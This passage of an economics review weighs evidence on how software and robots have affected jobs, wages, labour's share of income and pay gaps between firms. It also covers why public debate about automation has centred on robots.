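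This criticism applies to Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2022 model, which assumes competitive markets and so cannot represent a fall in pay that comes purely from a loss of bargaining power. But the estimates do not depend wholly on the model, because the link between displacement and wages appears in the data, and any rival account has to explain it. To explain this link, weaker unions would have to hurt routine workers more in automating industries than elsewhere, and controlling for union membership did not weaken the link.

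Bivens and Zipperer's strongest evidence comes from comparing times and places with similar technology. In the late 1990s the internet spread and productivity grew quickly, yet low unemployment brought healthy wage growth for most workers. After 2020 a tight labour market raised the pay of young workers without degrees and reduced the college wage premium. Since 2000 the employment rate of working-age Americans with only a high-school education has dropped sharply, while the equivalent rate has risen in Germany and Britain. These comparisons show that policy and demand can offset or outweigh the effects of technology, but not how wages would have changed without the technology.

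One of Bivens and Zipperer's examples is the electronic recorder in long-haul trucks. Trucking companies first used it to check that drivers took the rest that safety rules require. Now it also helps companies pay drivers only for the hours when the truck is moving. Drivers could use the same data to prove that they spent a day queuing at a port and deserved pay for it. Bivens and Zipperer think that the Teamsters, the drivers' union, would have defeated the device in the 1950s, when the union was much stronger.

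In a 2026 study, Acemoglu and Restrepo bring the two sides closer by dropping the assumption that similar workers always earn similar pay. Some workers earn more than comparable people, perhaps because of a union or a generous employer, which gives firms an extra reason to automate their jobs. Suppose a factory pays a machine operator $30 an hour, although the operator could earn only $22 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for $27. The factory saves $3 an hour by buying the machine, but the economy loses $5 because it spends $27 to free a worker whose labour is worth $22 elsewhere. The operator's pay falls by $8.

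Automation accounted for 52% of the growth in inequality between 1980 and 2016, according to new estimates reported by Dizikes (2026) in the MIT News article *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*. About 10 percentage points of this came from firms replacing workers who earned a wage premium. Dizikes also calls this a fifth of the overall growth in inequality, but 10 points out of 52 is about a fifth of automation's contribution. Targeting these workers cancelled 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from automation. It could also help explain why the wage losses in the 2022 study were larger than the competitive model implied.

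EPI could accept much of this and still dispute the conclusion. If a union won the premium and later became too weak to bargain over new machines, the operator's loss required both the machines and the union's weakness. Assigning a percentage of the loss to each is then somewhat arbitrary.

The estimates also leave out much of the increase in wage inequality. Acemoglu and Restrepo's percentages refer to differences between the average wages of groups, but by EPI's count, about 60% of the increase is between people with the same education. If automation explained 50% to 70% of the other 40%, it would account for 20% to 28% of the total increase. The true share could be higher, because the 500 groups also differ by age, sex, race and birthplace, and some of the inequality within education groups is between these smaller groups.

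The 2026 study does not close this gap. It found that, among workers in the groups that automation affected, the largest losses were between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay. Larger losses for a group's better-paid members make wages within the group more equal, so this kind of automation would have reduced the within-group inequality that EPI describes.

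## Software investment, labour's share of income and pay gaps between firms

Software could increase inequality in ways that estimates of task displacement don't measure, even without eliminating any occupation. A firm that spends more on software and less on wages shifts income from its staff to its owners. Firms that use a lot of software can take customers from firms that use little. Within a firm, a new system may raise an analyst's pay but not a receptionist's.

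Moving income from staff to owners matters because capital income is more concentrated than wages. Harrison (2025), in *Disentangling Various Explanations for the Declining Labor Share*, expresses the link with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it:

Gini = (labour share × concentration of labour income) + (capital share × concentration of capital income)

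If the concentration coefficient is 0.4 for labour income and 0.8 for capital income, a fall in the labour share from 60% to 55% raises the Gini coefficient for total income from 0.56 to 0.58, even though wages are no more unequal.

### Cheaper software and cheaper machines

The effect of cheaper capital on the labour share depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Aum and Shin, 2024) estimated that, at Korean firms, this elasticity was about 1.6 for software and about 0.6 for equipment.

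To see why it matters which side of one the figure falls on, suppose a firm spends $80 on wages and $20 on another input, and the price of that input halves:

| | Software (elasticity 1.6) | Equipment (elasticity 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount used per worker | About 3 times as much | About 1.5 times as much |
| Spending for every $80 of wages | Rises from $20 to $30 | Falls from $20 to $15 |
| Labour's share of the total | Falls from 80% to 73% | Rises from 80% to 84% |

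The software result is consistent with new programs doing work that staff used to do. Equipment may have a different effect because a cheaper drill still needs someone to operate it.

This difference may resolve an old disagreement. Studies of whole economies found that capital and labour were substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution above one, while most studies of individual firms found an elasticity below one. Aum and Shin suggest that the economy-wide results reflected the effect of software, which the firm-level studies had not separated from machinery.

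### Korea's labour share

Korean firms list the software they buy as a separate asset in their accounts, which let Aum and Shin separate software from equipment. In an earlier draft of their paper, Aum and Shin (2022) assumed that software and equipment cost the same throughout the country, while wages differ between districts. If firms can readily replace workers with software, manufacturers in high-wage districts should spend more on software for every won they pay in wages. They did, but they spent slightly less on equipment per won of wages.

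Productive local firms may push up local wages, so Aum and Shin used only the wage differences predicted by national trends in each district's service industries. Bosquet and colleagues used much the same method for routine jobs. In the draft, Aum and Shin's estimates for software ranged from 1.1 to 2.8 depending on the method, and the three lowest were statistically indistinguishable from one. It is therefore less certain that software lowers the labour share than the single figure of 1.6 suggests.

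They then combined the elasticities with the fall in software prices. In the 2024 version, Aum and Shin attribute two-thirds of the fall in Korea's labour share between 1990 and 2018 to software (2.9 of 4.4 percentage points). Replacing workers with software accounts for 48% of that effect, and higher markups for the other 52%. Markups rose partly because firms cut their costs with software and kept part of the saving as profit, and partly because production moved to software-heavy firms, which already had high markups and low labour shares.

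When production shifts towards firms that pay out less of their income in wages, the national labour share can fall even if no firm changes the share it pays. Suppose two firms of equal size pay out 50% and 70% of their income in wages, so their combined labour share is 60%. If the first firm grows until it produces 60% of the total, the combined share falls to 58%.

Cheaper equipment had little effect on the labour share, because it raised the share through substitution and lowered it through markups. The 2022 draft, which left markups out of its main calculation, had put software's contribution at about half.

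All of these figures depend on a price index for software, which is hard to construct because programs keep changing. If a program costs the same as last year's but does twice as much, its true price has fallen. Korea's official index has not captured such improvements well since 1994, so in the draft Aum and Shin used a correction of 3.15% a year from American statisticians. Over 24 years, this correction roughly halves the estimated price of software. A smaller one would have reduced software's estimated effect. The accounts also omit programs that firms write for themselves.

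Korea may also be an unusual case. Oh (2025), in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of Korea's Rising Labor Share*, examined the accounts of externally audited Korean firms and found that the corporate labour share has risen since the 2000s in every sector, especially at large firms. This does not flatly contradict Aum and Shin's draft, which shows the steepest fall between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s. But software kept getting cheaper after that, so either its effect weakened or something else outweighed it. Oh also found that Korean industries have become less concentrated, which fits poorly with an account in which production moves towards a group of software-heavy firms.

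The size of the fall in the labour share is itself somewhat uncertain. A shopkeeper's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the shop, and statisticians have to estimate the split. Kim (2023), in *Functional Income Distribution in Korea*, criticizes earlier Korean studies for including income from housing in their figures for the self-employed. Aum and Shin's draft may have the same problem for the years before 2009, when it relies on a broad measure of household business income.

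Song (2021), in *What drives labor share change?*, links the fall in labour's share of income to capital of all kinds, not only software, in fast-growing industries such as electronics, where firms can easily substitute capital for labour.

### Half of the American decline

The closest comparison for the United States is *On the Welfare Implications of Automation* (Eden and Gaggl, 2016). It estimates that information and communication technology (ICT), which includes computers and telephones as well as software, explains 3.3 of the 6.3 percentage points by which labour's share of US income fell between 1968 and 2013.

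No official statistic records how much income a computer earns for its owner. Eden and Gaggl estimated it by assuming that investors get the same return on every kind of asset. If that return is 5% a year, a $100 building that loses 3% of its value each year has to earn $8 a year, while a $100 computer that loses 30% has to earn $35. On this basis, ICT's share of national income rose from 1.2% in 1968 to 3.9% in 2013.

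Eden and Gaggl then built a model of the economy and chose its elasticities to reproduce the trends in income. The elasticity between ICT and labour was about 1.85, close to Aum and Shin's figure for software. But Aum and Shin estimated theirs from differences between firms, while Eden and Gaggl's is the value that would be needed if automation had caused the whole shift in pay from routine to non-routine work. Eden and Gaggl say they offer no new evidence on whether it did, or whether trade and offshoring were partly responsible.

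In the model, ICT moved more income from routine to non-routine workers than from workers to owners. Routine workers' share of national income fell by 15 percentage points, from 38.6% to 23.6%. Of this, 10.6 points went to non-routine workers and 3.3 to owners of ICT, and the model does not explain the remaining 1.1.

Pay can rise even when labour's share of income falls. Eden and Gaggl estimate that automation also accounts for 27% of the growth in American output per person since 1990. If output per person grows by 10% while the labour share falls from 60% to 57%, labour income per person still rises by 4.5%.

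The timing of the American decline gives mixed support to the software explanation. *Why Is the Labor Share Declining?* (Aum and Shin, 2020) links a faster fall in the labour share from 2000 to a rapid rise in software investment. According to the Economic Policy Institute, however, software investment grew much more slowly after 2002 than before. The labour share kept falling, and in 2022 it was the lowest since the Great Depression, according to *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2023), which adds that changes in product, labour and capital markets may have contributed along with technology.

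### Which employees gain

Software can also change how a firm divides its payroll among workers, which the labour share does not measure. *Twisting the Demand Curve* (Barth, Davis and colleagues, 2020) linked US Census Bureau records of firms' software spending between 2002 and 2014 to the earnings of 11.6 million workers.

Firms that use a lot of software differ from other firms in many ways. The fifth of firms with the most software per worker had over 30 times the revenue per worker of the fifth with the least, and employed more graduates. Barth and colleagues therefore followed individual workers in the same job over time and checked whether their pay was higher when the firm had more software per worker.

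They also ranked workers by how much they tend to earn wherever they work, and firms by how much they tend to pay whoever they hire. People who change employers make this possible. If most people who join a company get a 10% raise and lose it when they leave, the 10% reflects the company rather than its staff. The percentages below follow from the elasticities that Barth and colleagues report:

| Worker and firm | Elasticity of pay with respect to software | Rise in pay if software per worker doubles |
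|---|---|---|
| High-wage worker, high-wage firm | 0.05 | 3.5% |
| High-wage worker, middling firm | 0.03 | 2.1% |
| Low-wage worker, middling firm | 0.007 | 0.5% |
| Low-wage worker, low-wage firm | About 0 | None |

Software widened pay gaps within and between firms, though not by much. American software investment quadrupled between 1998 and 2017. If software per worker had also quadrupled, the best-placed workers' pay would have risen by about 7%, while the worst-placed workers would have gained nothing.

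Other equipment had the opposite pattern. Pay rose with equipment only among the lower three-fifths of workers and of firms.

Doubling software per worker went with about 2% more pay for people aged 25 to 49. The gain shrank steadily from age 50 and was close to zero after 65. Older workers gained more than younger ones from new equipment, which suggests that their smaller gain from software isn't just a result of being less able to bargain for a share of the firm's gains. This evidence became weaker when the researchers allowed for each firm's good and bad years, because older workers' extra gain from equipment was then much smaller.

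A problem for all of this research is that a firm whose sales jump may buy software and raise pay in the same year, so the software appears to have caused the raise. Barth and colleagues solve this problem for their comparisons of age groups within a firm by controlling for each firm's good and bad years, but this does not establish how large the average pay gain was.

The data also leave out much of the software that changed clerical work. The survey recorded only software that firms treated as an investment, about a third of the national total, and firms often treat word processors and payroll programs as running costs. The results therefore apply more to large systems such as Walmart's logistics software. Barth and colleagues measured changes in pay within a job, so they did not count it as a loss when a firm dismissed a clerk after buying a new system.

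### Higher requirements in white-collar jobs

New software can also keep people out of better-paid jobs. Contractor and Taska, in *The Effect of Software Adoption on Skill Demand and Wage Inequality*, studied American online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 to find when a firm's advertisements for an occupation first mentioned one of 97 types of software, such as accounting or statistical programs.

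After a firm adopted a new type of software in one occupation, its advertisements for that occupation were 1.1 percentage points more likely to ask for social skills and 0.8 points more likely to ask for analytical skills. A firm that is doing well might raise its standards anyway, so Contractor and Taska estimated this general trend from the firm's advertisements for occupations that had not adopted software. Without this correction, the effects would have been about 1.6 and 1.4 points. Vacancies rose by about 30% in the occupation that adopted the software and by about 5% elsewhere in the firm.

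They used these results in a model in which people can take only the jobs whose requirements they meet. For example, a sales assistant might qualify for a job with paper records but not for the same job with a customer database. As more firms buy the database, the assistant has fewer jobs to choose from, and the firms have to pay more to attract people who qualify. In the model, a 20% fall in software prices, about as large as the one in the 2010s, raises the pay premium for software-using jobs within an occupation by 12 percentage points. The pay gap between managerial or technical jobs and sales or administrative jobs also widens, by 20 points according to the paper's summary but by 7 according to its detailed results. If software did not raise skill requirements, inequality within white-collar work would be about 5% lower.

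Contractor and Taska estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.75 between software and managerial or technical workers, and 0.92 between software and sales or administrative workers. Both are below one, so cheaper software would raise the labour share in these jobs. These elasticities conflict with Aum and Shin's.

Part of the explanation may be that Aum and Shin studied Korean manufacturers, which employ many production workers, while Contractor and Taska studied American office jobs. Contractor and Taska's method probably matters too, because they counted a case of software adoption only if the firm advertised the same job again within three months. If a payroll program ended a firm's need to hire clerks, that case would be missing from the data, which biases the results towards jobs that software helped.

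### Pay gaps between firms

Since 1980, inequality has grown largely between firms rather than within them. *The Remainder Effect* (Bessen, Denk and Meng, 2022) argues that models of displacement do not address this. In those models, lower demand for clerks reduces clerks' pay everywhere, including at firms that never automated. This widens the pay gap between clerks and accountants inside each firm, but not the gap between clerks at different firms.

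Outsourcing could blur the distinction between pay gaps within firms and pay gaps between them. If a bank stops employing its own cleaners and hires a cleaning company, the pay gap between the cleaners and the bank's other staff becomes a gap between two firms, even if nobody's pay changes. Bessen and colleagues tried to allow for this.

They propose that automating some tasks makes it more valuable to do the remaining ones well. Suppose a product requires ten tasks and a mistake in any of them ruins it. If ten workers each do one task and get it right 90% of the time, 349 of every 1,000 items are sound. Replacing one worker with someone who is right 99% of the time adds 35 sound items. If machines do five of the tasks perfectly, 590 items are sound, and the same replacement adds 59. A firm that automates therefore has more reason to pay for skill than competitors that don't.

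Bessen and colleagues found 5,759 occasions when a firm sharply increased its hiring of software developers, which they took as a sign that it was building its own systems. Afterwards the firms listed more skills in their job advertisements and offered 8.7% more pay for similar jobs. This applied to routine and non-routine work, and to jobs with and without a degree requirement. The firms also hired fewer people for routine manual jobs and for jobs that did not require a degree.

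The 8.7% increase in advertised pay is much larger than the gains Barth and colleagues found, possibly because they followed workers who stayed in their jobs, while advertisements show what firms offer newcomers. A firm that asks for more skills is probably hiring different people from before. Some of the 8.7% may therefore come from hiring better-qualified people, which widens the pay gap between firms without raising existing staff's pay.

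Bessen and colleagues also found that, in online job advertisements in general, firms that pay more than others for similar jobs tend to ask for more skills. The firms' use of information technology accounts for most of that link. Causation is harder to establish here, because a profitable firm can afford both better software and higher pay.

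## Software and robots compared on the same measures

Software reaches about twice as many American workers as robots do. But workers whose jobs overlap most with what robots can do seem to have lost more, especially in pay, than those whose jobs overlap most with what software can do. The evidence that robots caused these losses is also better than the evidence that software did.

### How many workers each technology reaches

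The 2019 Annual Business Survey is useful for this comparison because the Census Bureau asked the same firms the same questions about each technology. From the answers, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated how widely American firms used each one between 2016 and 2018, and how often they used it to automate work that people had been doing:

| | Firms using it | Workers at those firms | Share of those workers whose firm uses it to automate | All workers whose firm uses it to automate |
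|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 2.0% | 15.7% | 66% | 10.4% |
| Dedicated equipment | 19.6% | 36.4% | 37% | 13.5% |
| Specialized software | 40.2% | 64.4% | 32% | 20.5% |

The last column is roughly the product of the two before it. Firms that buy robots are much more likely to want to replace labour than firms that buy specialized software, but software has the higher figure in the last column because far more people work at firms that have it.

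Very few firms use robots, but those that do are large. Installing a robot and fitting it into the production line can cost up to four times as much as the robot itself, and a small workshop cannot spread that cost over enough output. Only 8.7% of manufacturing firms used robots, but those firms employed 45.1% of manufacturing workers. The share of workers at firms with robots was 67.2% in car making and 75.4% in dairy processing. Robots were rare outside manufacturing.

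Software was spread much more evenly across industries than robots were. Acemoglu and colleagues found that, relative to the average, adoption varied almost four times as much between detailed industries for robots as for software. Firms with software also relied on it more, with about 44% reporting heavy use, compared with 15% to 18% of firms with robots or artificial intelligence.

The percentages in the last column are upper bounds because they count everyone on the payroll. This overcounting may be worse for one technology than the other, so the two-to-one ratio between software and robots is only approximate. The figures for robots and software cannot be added together, since most firms with robots also use specialized software.

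The survey may also understate how much work software has taken over since 1980. Firms could give several reasons for using a technology between 2016 and 2018. A firm that replaced its payroll clerks with a program in 1988 and bought a newer version in 2017 might truthfully say it was upgrading an outdated process and not mention automation. The Bureau's definition of specialized software also probably left out spreadsheets.

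The Census Bureau also asked firms whether each technology had changed the size of their workforce. Depending on the technology, firms that reported no change employed 67% to 78% of the workers at firms using it. Among the rest, more reported growth than cuts, except for robots, where the two were about equal. These answers are weak evidence about jobs in the whole economy, since the firms' competitors may have lost workers.

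### Matching patents to job tasks

The number of workers a technology reaches does not show how much they lose. Comparing the losses from software and robots requires a measure of exposure that works the same way for both. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, Webb (2019) built one from patents.

Webb measured how exposed occupations are to software by comparing the text of software patents with the descriptions of work tasks in the O*NET database. He reduced both texts to pairs of a verb and a noun. For example, a payroll clerk's task of computing wages and a patent for a system that computes employees' wages would both yield the pair "compute, wages". An occupation is highly exposed to software if the pairs from its tasks appear often in software patents. Webb measured exposure to robots in the same way, using robot patents.

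He then checked what had happened to the exposed occupations between 1980 and 2010. The table compares an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure, which is more exposed than three-quarters of the others, with one at the 25th percentile:

| | Robots | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 9% to 18% lower | 7% to 11% lower |
| Wages | 8% to 14% lower | 2% to 6% lower |

Each range covers estimates from different versions of the calculation. The employment ranges overlap, so robots and software may have had similar effects on the number of jobs in exposed occupations. The smallest estimated wage effect for robots is larger than the largest for software.

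Percentiles are ranks, however, so they don't show how much exposure differs between occupations. At the 75th percentile, robots might be able to do half of an occupation's tasks, and software only a fifth. This may be why Webb's wage estimates seem to conflict with Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2022 study, which found that wages fell by about the same amount for a group of workers that lost a tenth of its tasks, whether robots or software took over those tasks. Robots could lower pay more in exposed occupations by taking over more of the work there.

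Webb found that exposure to robots is highest in low-paid manual occupations and exposure to software is highest in middle-wage ones, as the routine-task model would suggest. Webb also found that men are more exposed than women to both technologies. The software result seems surprising because women hold most bookkeeping and clerical jobs, where job losses from software are best documented.

Webb finds that women are less exposed to software than men on average, partly because the average covers all occupations. Women hold most clerical jobs, which may be highly exposed, but they also hold most jobs in nursing, childcare and primary teaching, which software patents barely cover. Many software patents also cover the control of machinery and industrial processes, which mostly men operate.

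The method probably also misses some office software, because unpatented programs such as VisiCalc add nothing to an occupation's score. O*NET dates only from the late 1990s, so its descriptions of clerical work leave out tasks that computers had already taken over. Both gaps would make clerks look less exposed than they were, so Webb's result is poor evidence that software spared women.

Webb's estimates are also not causal. Firms moved a lot of repetitive assembly work abroad between 1980 and 2010, and many of the jobs most exposed to robots are assembly jobs. Some of the losses he links to robots may therefore come from offshoring. The same problem affects the software figures and his later use of them to forecast the effects of artificial intelligence.

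### Robots and jobs in American commuting zones

Researchers have come closer to measuring cause and effect for robots than for software, because firms installed robots in a few industries that are clustered in particular places. The car industry alone had 38% of the robots.

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. Data on robots exist by industry but not by commuting zone, so the study estimated each zone's exposure from the industries its people worked in. Detroit, with its car plants, was the most exposed. Its estimated exposure was about nine robots per thousand workers higher than that of West Palm Beach, Florida, which had very little.

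An American car maker might buy robots because its sales are falling or because it is in a dispute with its unions, and either could reduce employment even without robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted American robot use from the robots that the same industries installed in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, because an American company's sales or union disputes cannot easily explain robot purchases there.

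One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77%, compared with other zones. That is about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in local shops and construction, where workers who lose their wages spend less.

Gains elsewhere offset some of this local loss. Robots make cars cheaper for buyers in every zone, and the profits go to shareholders across the country. After Acemoglu and Restrepo included these gains, they estimated that robots reduced national employment by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42%. American firms added roughly 120,000 robots over the period, which implies a loss of about 400,000 jobs. MIT Sloan gives the same total.

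The national estimate is less certain than the local one because it depends on a model of trade between zones. Acemoglu and Restrepo had to assume, for example, that a robot cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over by 30% and does the work of three people.

The losses were largest among machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials around factories. Men lost more than women. The researchers found no increase in employment or pay even among people with postgraduate degrees, though they had expected highly educated workers to gain. About three-quarters of the additional people without work had left the labour force, so the unemployment rate would leave most of them out.

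Zones that later became exposed to robots had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990, so an older decline does not explain the results. The car industry is a bigger concern because it accounts for two-thirds of the differences in exposure between zones, so anything else that hurt car workers after 1990 could be mistaken for an effect of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore estimated the effects of robots in car making and in other industries separately. The two estimates were similar, though the one for other industries was less precise.

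When they extended the period to 2014, the job loss per robot was about 40% smaller and the wage loss about 40% larger. They suggest that as wages kept falling in the exposed zones, employers there may have hired some people back.

The same researchers estimate that Chinese imports reduced the share of people in work in these labour markets by about 1 percentage point, two and a half times the local effect of robots.

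### Robots in Germany and other countries

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the American method to German counties between 1994 and 2014 and found no effect of robots on total employment, even though German factories use many more robots per worker than American ones.

Robots reduced employment in German manufacturing, though by only about half as much as in the United States. New jobs in services, mostly in local firms that serve other businesses, made up for the loss. Dauth and colleagues used social security records to follow individual workers from job to job and see which of them were worse off.

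People who already worked in an exposed factory were more likely than others to stay with their employer. Many moved to different jobs in the same plant that were on average better paid and less routine. The harm fell mainly on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing and started their careers in services instead. More of them chose university over vocational training.

Average earnings hardly changed, but the earnings of similar workers diverged widely. Those who stayed at their plant gained, while those who had to change plants or industries or leave manufacturing lost a lot and did not easily recover. This gap opened between people with the same education, so skill-biased technological change cannot explain it.

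It isn't clear why Germany did better. Dauth and colleagues found that the losses in manufacturing were concentrated in areas with weaker unions, which supports Bivens and Zipperer's argument that a technology's effect depends on workers' bargaining power. But areas with strong unions may differ in other ways, such as larger and more profitable plants.

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries instead of places within one country. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, Graetz and Michaels found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. They found no effect on total employment, according to Dauth and colleagues.

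These results conflict less with the American ones than they appear to. A comparison of industries includes the welder's lost job in the car industry but not the lost job at the restaurant where the welder used to eat. The American estimate includes these indirect losses. Most of the countries with good robot data are also European, and the results for Europe may differ from those for the United States.

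### Robots and later careers

Workers who keep their job and pay can still lose future earnings if the better-paid jobs they might have moved into disappear. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, tried to measure this loss. They calculated the "career value" of an occupation in a given place, which is the lifetime earnings a worker in it can expect, taking into account the chance of moving to a better-paid occupation later. A construction foreman's job, which often leads to managing projects, might have a higher career value than a job that pays slightly more but doesn't lead to a better-paid one.

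They used more than 18 million résumés, collected from job boards between 2000 and 2017, to find out which occupations lead to which others. They then compared local areas, using European robot adoption to predict American adoption, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo had done. One more robot per thousand workers reduced career values in an area by about 1.5%, or $3,360. Lower wages accounted for two-thirds of this, and worse chances of moving up for the rest.

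On these figures, a study of wages alone would miss a third of the loss. People with 6 to 20 years of experience lost the most, probably because they had already invested in a particular career. College graduates lost about as much as everyone else.

Résumés from job boards are not a random sample of workers, and people who rarely look for jobs online may have different careers. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that the measure of local exposure is rough, because firms concentrate their robots in fewer places than the mix of local industries would suggest.

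Software might close off careers in a similar way. In Contractor and Taska's model, software raises the requirements for office jobs, so some people no longer qualify for the next step in their careers. But Petrova and colleagues studied only robots, so we cannot tell from their figures whether a filing clerk's prospects fell by more or less than a welder's.

### Computers and software in the same studies

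Acemoglu and Restrepo also tested whether computers had hurt commuting zones as robots had. They estimated how much each zone's industries had increased their stock of information technology and included this in the same calculation as robots. They found no loss of jobs or pay from information technology, and wages grew slightly faster in the zones with more of it.

This test combines different technologies, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that computers are harmless and robots are not. Its information technology category includes both a laptop that helps an architect draw faster and a program that replaces a billing clerk.

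Blanas, Gancia and Lee (2019), in *Who Is Afraid of Machines?*, measured software separately from other information and communication technology, mainly hardware, in 30 industries in 10 high-income countries from 1982 to 2005. Over those years the stock of hardware grew from less than 3% of industry output to just over 20%, while the stock of software grew from less than 1% to almost 5%. Any measure that combines them therefore mostly reflects hardware.

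Employment grew faster for every group of workers in industries that added more hardware, but in industries that added more software it grew more slowly or fell for young workers and for those with low or medium levels of education. In industries with a lot of routine work, however, both hardware and software were associated with job losses.

Unlike most researchers, Blanas and colleagues took their robot data from the United Nations' records of international trade. They treated a country as more exposed if it usually bought its robots from countries whose robot exports to the rest of the world were growing quickly, and they expected the effect to be largest in industries with a lot of routine work. Robots reduced employment among low-skilled workers. They also reduced employment among young people and women in manufacturing, but raised it for all age groups in services.

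Blanas and colleagues conclude that software had broadly similar effects to robots, but the evidence for robots is stronger. The robot results are probably causal, because world trade in robots has little to do with conditions in any one industry. The software results are only correlations. An industry already shifting towards skilled staff has more reason to buy software, so the software may follow the change in staff instead of causing it. All the estimates compare industries, so they do not show whether overall employment fell.

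The studies also disagree about how robots affect women and men. Blanas and colleagues found that robots hurt women in manufacturing and helped men in services, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo found larger job losses among American men. The difference may come partly from the countries studied, since only Acemoglu and Restrepo's result is specific to the United States. The age of the data may also matter, because women moved out of routine jobs over the period that Blanas and colleagues studied.

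Software is harder to study than robots because it is nearly everywhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo could compare Detroit with places that had almost no robots, but every American city has payroll programs. If software eliminates the same proportion of clerical jobs in every city, a comparison between cities will show no effect, however many clerks lose their jobs. Their data also start in 1990, after routine office work had begun to decline. Finding no local effect from information technology is therefore weaker evidence than finding a local effect from robots.

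### Loss per worker and total loss

A technology can do more harm per exposed worker but less harm overall if it affects fewer people. Suppose that in one town, robots affect 100 workers and eliminate 12 of their jobs, while software affects 200 workers and eliminates 16. The chance of losing a job is 12% for workers exposed to robots and 8% for those exposed to software, but software eliminates more jobs in total.

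In the business survey, 20.5% of workers were exposed to software and 10.4% to robots, so robots would have to do about twice as much harm per exposed worker to do the same total harm. The midpoint of Webb's range for the fall in employment is 13.5% for robots and 9% for software, a ratio of 1.5, which would mean software eliminated more jobs. For the fall in wages, the midpoints are 11% and 4%, a ratio of nearly 3, which would mean robots caused more lost pay.

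This calculation is rough. The survey counts everyone at a firm in 2016–2018, while Webb ranked occupations by their exposure and followed them from 1980 to 2010, so they cover different groups of workers. Data on how widely software was used in the 1980s and 1990s could easily change the result.

Other evidence also suggests that software has had a larger total effect than robots, though it does not isolate software's effect. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2022 study, software and dedicated machinery together explained more of the variation in industries' labour shares than robots did. The number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell by about 510,000 between 1980 and 2018, more than the estimated 400,000 jobs lost to robots nationwide by 2007. But the robot estimate is net of jobs created elsewhere in the economy, while the clerk figure covers a single occupation and includes losses that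 software did not cause.

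## Why public debate has focused on robots

Business software may well have eliminated more American jobs than robots have, but public debate about automation in the 2010s often seemed to be only about robots. Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens's *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (Economic Policy Institute, 2017) lists headlines such as "We're So Unprepared for the Robot Apocalypse" in the *Washington Post* and "Learning to Love Our Robot Co-workers" in the *New York Times Magazine*. A list of headlines doesn't show what most of the coverage was about, though.

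### What counts of news stories show

The best count comes from Austria. Brantner and Saurwein (2021), in *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility*, searched Austrian newspapers, magazines and broadcast transcripts from 1991 to 2018 for words meaning robot, algorithm, artificial intelligence or automation. The search produced 45,034 items. They drew a random sample of 1,500 and classified the 1,176 that really dealt with the subject:

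| Subject | Share of items | Share of those items that mention a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| Automation in general | 18.6% | 43.4% |
| Artificial intelligence | 15.1% | 48.0% |
| Algorithms | 9.7% | 61.4% |

Robots took up more than half of the coverage, but it mostly did not present them as a threat. Items about robots were the least likely to mention a risk and had the most positive tone. Only 101 of the 1,176 items, about 9%, mentioned job losses. The search terms did not include a word for software, so a report on a bank's new accounting program would enter the sample only if it used one of the other terms.

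*How the US Media Covers the Future of Work* (Ndulue, 2019) draws on 30,167 stories, mostly from 2018, that combined a technology term such as "robot" or "automation" with a term such as "jobs". Fewer than 2% had "robots" and "jobs" in the same sentence as "take", "steal" or "destroy". But of the ten stories that other outlets linked to most, four had "robot" in the title, including one about a machine that flips burgers. Two had "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title, and none had "software", which was not among Ndulue's search terms.

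Nobody seems to have counted how often journalists blamed job losses on robots and how often on business software, so the claim that public debate focused on robots is plausible for the most prominent stories but unproven for the rest.

The claim that public debate focuses on robots also fits the 2010s better than the present. Almost three-quarters of the Austrian items on artificial intelligence appeared in the last three years of the sample, and by 2018 they had nearly caught up with items on robots. In 2026, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026). Most AI is software, so people now argue about software, but seldom about the payroll and accounting programs that changed office work after 1980.

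### How a forecast about computers became one about robots

Public debate may have focused on robots partly because people use "robot" loosely for any machine that does a person's work.

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. In their summary, *Improving technology now means that nearly 50 percent of occupations*, they attribute the threat to "computerisation" by machines that draw on large amounts of data. Coelli and Borland (2019) explain how Frey and Osborne reached the figure in *Behind the headline number*.

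Frey and Osborne first met a group of machine-learning experts and picked 70 occupations that they felt sure about classifying. They marked 37 of these as automatable, meaning that "state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment" could do all of the occupation's tasks, given enough data.

Next they chose nine ratings from the O*NET database for things that machines did badly, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical model learned how these ratings related to the 70 labels, then estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated.

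Finally, they added up everyone who worked in an occupation with a probability of at least 0.7. An occupation with 1,000 workers added all of them to the total if its probability was 0.71, but none if it was 0.69. The total came to 47% of American workers in 2010.

The figure describes what machines might be able to do within a decade or two. It does not account for whether firms would find the machines worth buying or whether new jobs would appear. Frey and Osborne wrote that "we make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", although they also said the high-risk occupations were likely to be replaced "relatively soon".

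Computer-controlled equipment includes robots, so a headline about robots was partly right. But the occupations with the highest probabilities of automation included some in which a robot arm would be no use, such as telemarketers and bank clerks who open new accounts, both at 0.99, and brokerage clerks, at 0.98.

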